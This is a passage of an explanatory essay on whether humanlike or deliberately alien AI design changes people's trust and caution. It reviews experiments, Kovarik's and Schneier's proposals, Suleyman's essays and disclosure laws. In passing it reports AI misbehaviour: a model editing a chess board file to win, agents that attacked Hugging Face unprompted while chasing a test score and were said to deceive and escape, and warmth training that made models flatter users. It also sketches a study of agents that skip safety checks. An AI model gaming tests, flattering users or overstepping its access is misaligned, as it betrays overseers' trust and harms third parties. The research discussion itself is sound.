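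However, only about 100 people in each country used each version, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.40 or more. The researchers compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. About five would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect. The Brazilian result is more convincing because several outcomes moved together, but both findings need a larger test.

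### Perceived humanness and financial risk

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, most of them in the United States, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had eight versions, covering every combination of image (a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer), name (David or a code such as "bot#156") and writing style (humanlike or machine-like). Afterwards, participants rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

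The chatbot's writing style did the most to make it seem human, and its name made no difference. But none of these features changed trust significantly. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* distinguishes the humanlike features designers build in from the human qualities people infer from them. Reani and colleagues assigned the features at random, but their main results concern the inferences. People who found the chatbot more human tended to trust it more.

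The researchers separated trust in the chatbot's competence from trust in its goodwill. Each extra point of perceived humanness went with 0.218 points more trust in its competence, and each extra point of that trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives the link that runs through trust:

0.218 × (−0.320) ≈ −0.07

Humanness was also linked to perceived risk directly, in the opposite direction. The balance depended on how much people said they knew about finance:

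| Change in perceived risk for each extra point of humanness | Little financial knowledge | Much financial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Through trust in competence | −0.093 | −0.060 |
| Directly | +0.042 (not significant) | +0.161 |
| Sum | −0.05 | +0.10 |

The sums leave out a smaller link through trust in goodwill. Among people with little financial knowledge, the two effects nearly cancel out. Knowledgeable people who found the chatbot more human thought its advice riskier, perhaps because, as Reani and colleagues suggest, an emotional tone can sound like selling. Across all participants, perceived humanness was associated with slightly higher perceived risk, so the reassuring link through trust was present in these data but did not outweigh the opposing effect.

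The link between perceived humanness and trust may not be causal either. Someone who already likes chatbots may find one more human and also trust it more. The comparison between randomly assigned versions would be better evidence, but it had too few participants to settle the question. The most and least humanlike versions differed by 0.57 points in perceived humanness. If perceived humanness causes trust at the rate above, that difference would raise trust in the chatbot's competence by about 0.12 points (d ≈ 0.14). Researchers would need about 800 people per group to detect such an effect reliably, but each version had about 157.

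### Warmth, competence and metaphors

In the trust game experiment, the humanlike design did not significantly affect how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied warmth and competence separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Their 115 participants, with an average age of 21, each had 18 exchanges with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. About half used versions that differed in warmth and competence, and the rest used versions that differed in how far they seemed to share the user's feelings and understand the user's point of view. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose from the lowest to the highest level of each quality.

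| Quality | Seemed more human by | Trusted more by |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | 2.31 |
| Sharing feelings | 0.49 | No significant change |
| Understanding the user's view | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, which may explain why a friendlier chatbot did not attract more money in the trust game. But warmth did raise trust by 0.60 points, which gives some support to the argument about false reassurance. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of warmth in ordinary use, though, because participants tried nine versions in a row and could easily notice the contrast. Kadambi and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training language models to be warm made them less reliable and more likely to flatter users.

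To find out how people picture AI outside such experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to describe AI with a metaphor. Many compared it to a tool, a brain or a search engine, and a few to a thief. One chose a tame wolf, "really cool but has potential to be dangerous", which is close to Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub.

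The researchers used a language model to estimate how humanlike each metaphor was, by comparing how natural it sounded with "he" or "she" in place of "AI" and with "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so a teacher counts as a humanlike metaphor. Over the period, humanlike metaphors became 34% more common and the average warmth score rose by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. People who gave warmer metaphors also trusted AI more, but this is only a correlation. Humanness and trust did not always go together, since women and non-binary people gave more humanlike metaphors than men but trusted AI less.

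Yet in Pew's surveys, Americans' concern about AI hardly changed between August 2023 and August 2024, even though they had come to picture AI as warmer and more human. If warmth reassured people about AI in general, something else must have raised their concern by about as much.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether the way others describe AI changes what people believe and do. They showed 470 people either a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. Those who saw the companion video credited language models with more thoughts and feelings than the others did, but trusted the models' output less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77 out of 7).

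In a second study, 604 people answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People accepted Theta's answers about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But those who had watched the machine video accepted 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing the benefit that advocates of visibly alien AI hope for. A video reminding people that the system is a machine made them slightly more careful where they had reason to be. However, any attentive reader could have spotted the contradictions. The main analysis did not test whether the video helped people reject answers that were consistent but wrong, which are harder to catch.

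### Humanlike machines as a threat

Research on robots suggests that resemblance to humans can itself alarm people. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human–machine distinctions*, showed participants pictures of plainly mechanical robots, robots with a roughly human shape, and androids that look like people. Participants thought the androids blurred the line between humans and robots most, and this explained why they also expected androids to do more damage to humans. The proposed explanation is that people value what sets their group apart and feel threatened when something else becomes too similar. Nijssen, Damen and their co-authors (2020) later found the same pattern.

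Ferrari and colleagues found that the robots' appearance explained the damage people expected, but the degree of mind people attributed to the robots did not. A chatbot has no body, so it may not trigger this reaction, however well it talks.

Capability may also affect whether people see a system as a threat. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes an experiment in which people watched mock interviews with a very humanlike robot or one that looked much less human. They saw the humanlike robot as a threat only when the narrator said it outperformed people. This finding fits 2023, when chatbots became both more fluent and more capable and public concern jumped. It fits AlphaGo less well, since some people who followed its match felt threatened by a program with no face or voice.

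Humanlike design can also fail to make a system seem more human. In the experiment in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, people rated a machine-like counsellor as more authentic and more human than a humanlike one. Their trust in the two did not differ significantly.

These studies are the strongest experimental evidence that humanness makes people more cautious, but the caution may be misdirected. An android in a photograph might only greet hotel guests, while a faceless industrial arm can crush somebody. Making robots look less human might reassure people who worry about the distinction between humans and machines, but it would not make the robots safer.

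### Stakes, measures, expertise and culture

The disagreement is partly due to researchers measuring different reactions: sending points to a chatbot, accepting its answer, calling its advice risky and fearing for humanity. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that trust is a state of mind, whereas overreliance is a behavior. A person may distrust a chatbot and still use its answer to save time. This may be why the videos changed how much people said they trusted language models but not how often they went along with Theta.

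The stakes were low in all these experiments. Most people in the trust game had just been chatting about something like food and could lose only a small bonus. Reani and colleagues chose a higher-stakes subject, but nobody had to invest any savings. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for medical advice or emotional support in a crisis. Pressure can change people's behaviour a great deal, and may have done so when volunteers followed a robot through a smoke-filled building.

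People with expertise in a subject can judge an AI system by more than its manner. In the finance experiment, perceived humanness was less closely linked to trust among people who said they knew more about investing. But participants rated their own knowledge, so some who rated it highly may have been confident rather than knowledgeable.

Culture affects how human a chatbot seems, even when its design stays the same. In the first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria rated a chatbot 3.98 out of 5 for humanness on average, compared with 3.29 for the same chatbot in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The studies of financial advice, warmth, metaphors and videos relied mainly or entirely on people in the United States, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

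### What the experiments leave out

None of the chatbot experiments included a visibly alien system. The least humanlike chatbot in the trust game had a robot emoji and a neutral tone, but it ran on GPT-4o and wrote as fluently as the others. If fluency made people send 20 extra points, and a name and a warm manner added nothing, all four groups would send the same inflated amount. The researchers would then find no difference between the groups, just as they would if fluency had no effect. Their result is therefore evidence against an effect of humanlike touches, but it provides almost no evidence about fluency.

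Trusting a chatbot's advice is also different from judging whether AI endangers society. People can rely on a chatbot for recipes and still want governments to restrict the companies that make it. Trust in chatbots may even rise as concern about AI grows. Competence raised trust the most in the study by Kadambi and colleagues, but the competence of language models was also a large part of why Hinton and Bengio became alarmed. A researcher who measured only trust would have mistaken the two men's growing respect for the technology for a fall in caution.

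### An experiment with a visibly alien system

A better experiment could ask people to supervise an AI agent that runs a simulated warehouse. The agent's abilities would be the same for everyone, but one group would deal with it through a warm, fluent chatbot, another through a plain list of its actions, and a third through shifting patterns of symbols, with a key for decoding them. Without the key, the third group would be cautious simply because they had less information. The researchers would also need to check that all three groups thought the agent equally competent, since people often mistake strangeness for malfunction, as the commentators did with move 37.

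Half of each group would supervise a safe agent, and the other half would supervise one that skips safety checks to finish sooner and leaves small clues, such as impossibly short inspection times. Supervisors could spend time inspecting records, limit what the agent may do, or shut it down. They would also write down what they thought might go wrong. The researchers could then measure how cautious people were, which danger they had in mind and how much damage they prevented.

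The safe agents are essential to the design. Suppose 30% of supervisors restrict the friendly agent and 60% restrict the alien one, whether or not either agent is skipping checks. Alienness would then have made people more cautious but no better at telling unsafe agents from safe ones. If instead 60% restricted the unsafe alien agent but only 30% restricted the safe alien one, the agent's strangeness would have helped them notice the clues.

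An experiment that tests three displays, each with safe and unsafe agents, would have six groups. To reliably detect whether the display changes the gap between safe and unsafe agents by 0.20 standard deviations, researchers would need about 785 people in each group, or roughly 4,700 in all, about a third more than Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited. The experiment should run in several countries, and it should last for weeks because a strange display may stop seeming strange over time.

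To study how people judge AI's danger to society, the researchers could ask Pew's question about concern and excitement before and after participants supervise an agent. They could also ask participants how likely they think it is that humans will lose control of AI, and let them give part of their pay to a group that campaigns for stricter rules. Because most people learn about such dangers from the news and never supervise an agent, a separate set of participants could read a report of an AI break-in that quotes the agents in either plain English or garbled shorthand. The two reports should otherwise be identical, including what the agents managed to do and whom they harmed.

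## Proposals to make AI seem less human

On 28 July 2023, the AI researcher Vojta Kovarik proposed deliberately building chatbots that feel strange, in a post titled *AI Awareness through Interaction with Blatantly Alien Models*. The post attracted little notice, with 7 points and five comments listed on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong. But it is unusually direct about how visible alienness is supposed to make people safer.

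Kovarik thinks people would take the risks of AI more seriously if they felt its alienness instead of only hearing about it. Companies make that feeling unlikely by giving an assistant a human name and the kind of chat window people use with their friends. If that feeling became common enough, governments might regulate AI better and developers might take more care. People would also understand that a very capable system can manipulate them and can have security holes. Kovarik also hopes to prevent some misguided debates about AI rights, but admits that this might prevent justified ones too.

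### Ways to make a chatbot strange

Kovarik's mildest idea is an interface that starts as an ordinary chat and gradually reveals the model's settings. Users might see the hidden instructions that a company places before every conversation, or turn a dial that makes the model more cheerful. One real setting, called temperature, controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 ÷ temperature)

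Suppose a chatbot has just written "I am" and is choosing between three words, with invented probabilities:

| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorry | 91% | 70% | 52% |
| sure | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| afraid | 2% | 10% | 20% |

Someone can move the slider to make an apology more or less likely, even though the chatbot hasn't done anything better or worse. The usual chat window doesn't show this.

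The other ideas change the chatbot itself. An "unreliable genie" would take every command literally, so blatantly that nobody would follow its advice by accident. Another assistant would seem to have a steady personality and then switch to a different one. Kovarik describes a cruel version, an AI girlfriend that abandons its persona once the user has fallen in love, and asks readers not to build it. A gentler version would warn users beforehand and switch after an hour.

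The last assistant would be superhuman at something impressive but deliberately make mistakes at it. Kovarik worried that people who saw GPT-4's silly errors concluded that it was stupid, when it was better than people at some tasks and worse at others. As the errors became rarer, users might forget about them and rely on the model too much.

### Whether the strangeness is real

The forum writer 1a3orn, who later catalogued strange written reasoning, objected that four of the five ideas make a language model seem more alien than it is. The literal genie is the clearest example, because language models learn from human text and people rarely take commands literally. If someone asks a model how to get a parent out of a burning building, it will suggest ways that keep the parent alive. 1a3orn would rather show people what models are actually bad at, and wants to persuade only by means that would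 work "if and only if what we were saying was true".

Another reader liked the revealing interface but had strong reservations about the rest. A popular drawing shows a language model as a monster wearing a smiley-face mask. This reader thought Kovarik was asking for creepier masks, and that taking the mask off would be more honest.

Kovarik conceded that the genie was too artificial and that natural failures make more honest demonstrations. But he replied that models can be alien without feeling alien, and that the rare occasions when this shows may matter most. For example, an attacker might trick somebody's AI assistant into giving up private information, or an AI agent might play a trustworthy character for longer than any human con artist would find worthwhile.

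That answer justifies warning people about real weaknesses, but not inventing new ones. 1a3orn's rule is close to what Bayes' rule requires of evidence. A developer can make safe and unsafe models switch personalities equally easily, so seeing a model do this should not change anyone's estimate of how dangerous it is. The revealing interface is accurate, but it has a similar limit, because safe and unsafe models both have a temperature setting.

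Palisade's chess test would make a better exhibit. Visitors could tell a model to win and watch it edit the file that stores the board. This behavior is both strange and real, and it resembles a failure that matters in paid work. The exhibitor would have to tell visitors how often it happens and that the test leaves no honest way to win, or this exhibit would mislead them too. The exhibit would also need regular updating. Kovarik's own example of alienness was that a model could write a good essay but not count the words in a sentence, and leading models have since become much better at counting.

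### Voices that buzz

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed that every talking AI pass its voice through a ring modulator. This device gave the Daleks, the robotic villains of *Doctor Who*, their voices in the 1960s.

A ring modulator multiplies the sound of the voice by a steady, low wave. If the voice contains a tone of 200 cycles per second (Hz) and the wave has a frequency of 30 Hz, the product contains two new tones:

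sin(2π·200t) × sin(2π·30t) = ½ cos(2π·170t) − ½ cos(2π·230t)

Schneier and Raghavan suggest altering AI voices with a wave of 30 to 80 Hz, mixed in at a strength of at least 20%. A 30 Hz wave, for example, turns a 200 Hz tone into one of 170 Hz and one of 230 Hz. A human voice consists largely of tones at whole multiples of its pitch, and the new tones break that pattern, which makes the voice sound metallic. The effect doesn't limit what the AI can say, and it works in any language and on a clip only a second long, whereas a spoken label takes time and has to be translated.

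Readers of Schneier's blog were less sure about the sound. Some thought it resembled a bad phone line more than a robot. One said it hurt to listen to through headphones, and another, with slightly impaired hearing, could barely understand the stronger sample. These few comments are weaker evidence than a listening test, but they suggest that the effect may be less recognisable and harder to follow than the proposal assumes.

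Several readers also pointed out that criminals would leave the modulator off. Schneier and Raghavan expect this, and reply that most artificial voices will come from large companies' software. For illustration, suppose that of 1,000 phone calls, people make 700, companies' machines make 290 and scammers' machines make 10, and all the machines sound human.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
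| Calls with a natural voice | 1,000 | 710 |
| Chance that a natural voice is a person | 70% | 99% |
| Chance that a natural voice is a scammer's machine | 1% | 1.4% |

The rule would let people recognise 290 of the 300 machines by their buzz. But a natural voice would then seem like good evidence of a person, and the only machines that still had one would belong to scammers. The absence of a buzz would falsely reassure people who heard those machines.

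Schneier and Raghavan mainly worry that people may befriend a machine that serves "an agenda set by the person who controls it". Their proposal addresses that danger fairly well, because a buzz in the voice can remind a caller throughout the conversation that they are talking to a machine. The buzz would not help against an agent that breaks into computers without speaking to anyone.

### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

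Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division, which makes the chatbot Copilot. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025) warned that companies could soon build an AI that seems conscious but isn't. Developers would need to combine fluent language and an empathetic personality with long memory, apparent desires and the freedom to set goals and use tools. They could do this largely with existing models and written instructions, without expensive new training. Suleyman feared that users would become deluded or dependent, and that many would campaign for AI rights.

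Suleyman argues that companies should build AI that does its job while showing as few signs of consciousness as possible. In his view, a chatbot should not claim to suffer or to feel shame or jealousy. He also wants developers to build in "moments of disruption" that remind users of the AI's limits, and suggests that the law might require them. These moments resemble Kovarik's personality switch, but Suleyman wants them to remind users gently rather than shock them.

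The proposal is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's other aims. In the same essay he wants to build "the most useful and supportive AI companion imaginable", and he says that an AI that remembers things and can act is far more useful than one that can't. In IBM's *How to stop AI from seeming conscious*, Francesca Rossi, who leads the company's work on AI ethics, sees merit in his idea but says that developers may add language, memory and empathy for separate, useful reasons and end up with a system that seems conscious. Suleyman, by contrast, had written that such a system would not arise by accident.

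Suleyman's worry was also about people's beliefs rather than what AI might do. He called it "unhelpful and simplistic anthropomorphism" to fear that deception or runaway self-improvement could emerge without anyone designing it. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) described those agents as able to "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice", and asked readers to imagine that the agents had also believed people were violating their rights.

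Suleyman's second essay criticizes Anthropic, whose constitution for its Claude models leaves open whether Claude deserves moral consideration. Anthropic trains Claude on that document, so Suleyman reasons that Claude's uncertainty about its own status is no evidence of an inner life. This argument is sound, and by the same reasoning, a chatbot's denial of feelings is no evidence that it lacks them if a company trained it to make that denial. He also claims that a model that believes it may deserve moral consideration might be impossible to control, which is harder to assess. The July agents caused their damage while pursuing a test score, so removing any belief in their own rights would not have removed that motive or closed the hole in the test environment.

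Suleyman's language could even make people less careful. He calls AIs "sequence completion engines, internally hollow", which is close to the "stochastic parrots" view that Hinton blames for public calm. People can believe that an AI feels nothing and still fear what it may do, as Suleyman does, but some readers will take "hollow" to mean "harmless". In November 2026 he said he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*).

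### Laws on disclosure and companions

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to tell people they are dealing with a machine, rather than to make the machine seem strange. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a company to give a clear notice if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human" (California Legislature, *CA SB243*). Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test. The law also exempts chatbots used only for customer service.

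An earlier version of the bill required the notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours afterwards, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The final law keeps the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows to be minors. Companies must also have and publish a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and report each year how often they referred people to crisis services, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

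The EU's disclosure duty covers many more systems. Article 50 of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design any AI that deals directly with people so that it discloses that it is AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the duty's start date.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services for comment in December 2025. The draft barred companies from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or encouraging dependence. It also barred services that imitate an elderly user's relatives.

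| | California, SB 243 | EU, AI Act, Article 50 | China, draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Companion chatbots | AI that deals directly with people | AI that imitates human personality and offers emotional interaction |
| Must users learn that it is AI? | If a reasonable person would be misled | Unless it is obvious | Always |
| Repeated reminders | Every three hours, for known minors | None | When a user seems dependent, and a prompt to take a break after two hours |
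| Limits on humanlike design | Few, mainly sexual content for minors | None in this article | Yes |

The California and EU rules are meant to prevent deception about what the user is talking to. An adult who downloads an app called an AI companion is not deceived about that, so the company may not have to give them any notice. They may still become attached to the companion or trust it too much. China's draft comes closer to addressing this problem because it also covers dependence and design. None of these provisions is meant to keep AI under human control.

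### What people do when they know

Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot can greatly change how they behave. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong and colleagues studied sales calls by a financial company to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot sold as much as the company's skilled staff when it did not reveal that it was a chatbot. When it revealed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the same chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

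Such caution is strong but indiscriminate. Suppose 100 customers would buy without the disclosure, and the product suits half of them. If disclosure cuts purchases by 80% in both groups, it prevents 40 bad purchases and 40 good ones. People may have a right to know who is calling regardless of what they buy, but the result does not show that knowing helped them choose better.

Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found a similar drawback in 2019, when they had people play a repeated game in which both players gain if they cooperate. Software was better than human players at getting people to cooperate, but it lost this advantage when people knew they were playing with software.

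Labels had much less effect in a study of political persuasion by Isabel Gallegos, Chen Shani and colleagues (2025). They showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, which were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. Nearly all the participants who saw a label believed it, but the messages were about equally persuasive in all three cases. A reader can weigh a written argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas a customer on the phone has to decide whether to trust the caller. Labels may therefore offer little protection against machines that sway voters, the danger that worried Bengio and Blumenthal.

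These experiments compared people who knew they were talking to a machine with people who did not. Nearly all chatbot users already know this, and the experiments do not show whether a more alien manner would make them more careful. The trust game tested small differences in manner, which had no measurable effect on how much money people risked.

### The trust that a machine-like manner earns

A mechanical manner can also make people trust a system more. Many people assume that machines are precise, impartial and discreet, which psychologists call the machine heuristic. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim (2019) tested it with 160 people who booked a flight by chat and then had to give their credit card details. Those who held this assumption more strongly were more willing to give the details to a machine-like agent than to a human one. But a machine can leak a card number as easily as a person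 can, and it is run in its operator's interests.

People trusted machines in Logg and colleagues' work on advice and in the study of the robot in the smoky building, whereas the video that presented language models as machines made people slightly more careful. The difference may depend on what kind of machine people imagine. They will probably trust a robotic voice with figures if it reminds them of a calculator, but may give up on it if it reminds them of an automated phone menu.

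A bank could therefore comply with Schneier and Raghavan's proposal and still profit from it. Its AI adviser, speaking in a buzzing voice, might sound neutral while recommending the bank's own funds. Callers would know they were talking to a machine but might overlook the interests of the company behind it, which were the danger Schneier and Raghavan had in mind.

Companies have commercial reasons to resist such proposals. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists engagement, comfort, trust and higher consumption among the reasons for giving AI human features. Users often want those features too. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth, with the cooler GPT-5. So many people protested that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. A company that made its chatbot seem less human on its own would risk losing users to a friendlier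 rival, so the change would probably need a law or an industry-wide agreement.

Even a law could not remove all of a chatbot's resemblance to a person. Olteanu and colleagues note that language alone readily makes a system seem human, whether or not its designers intended this. Developers can remove a chatbot's name, its apologies and phrases such as "I feel", but a chatbot that could not write natural sentences would be of little use for drafting a letter or explaining a diagnosis.
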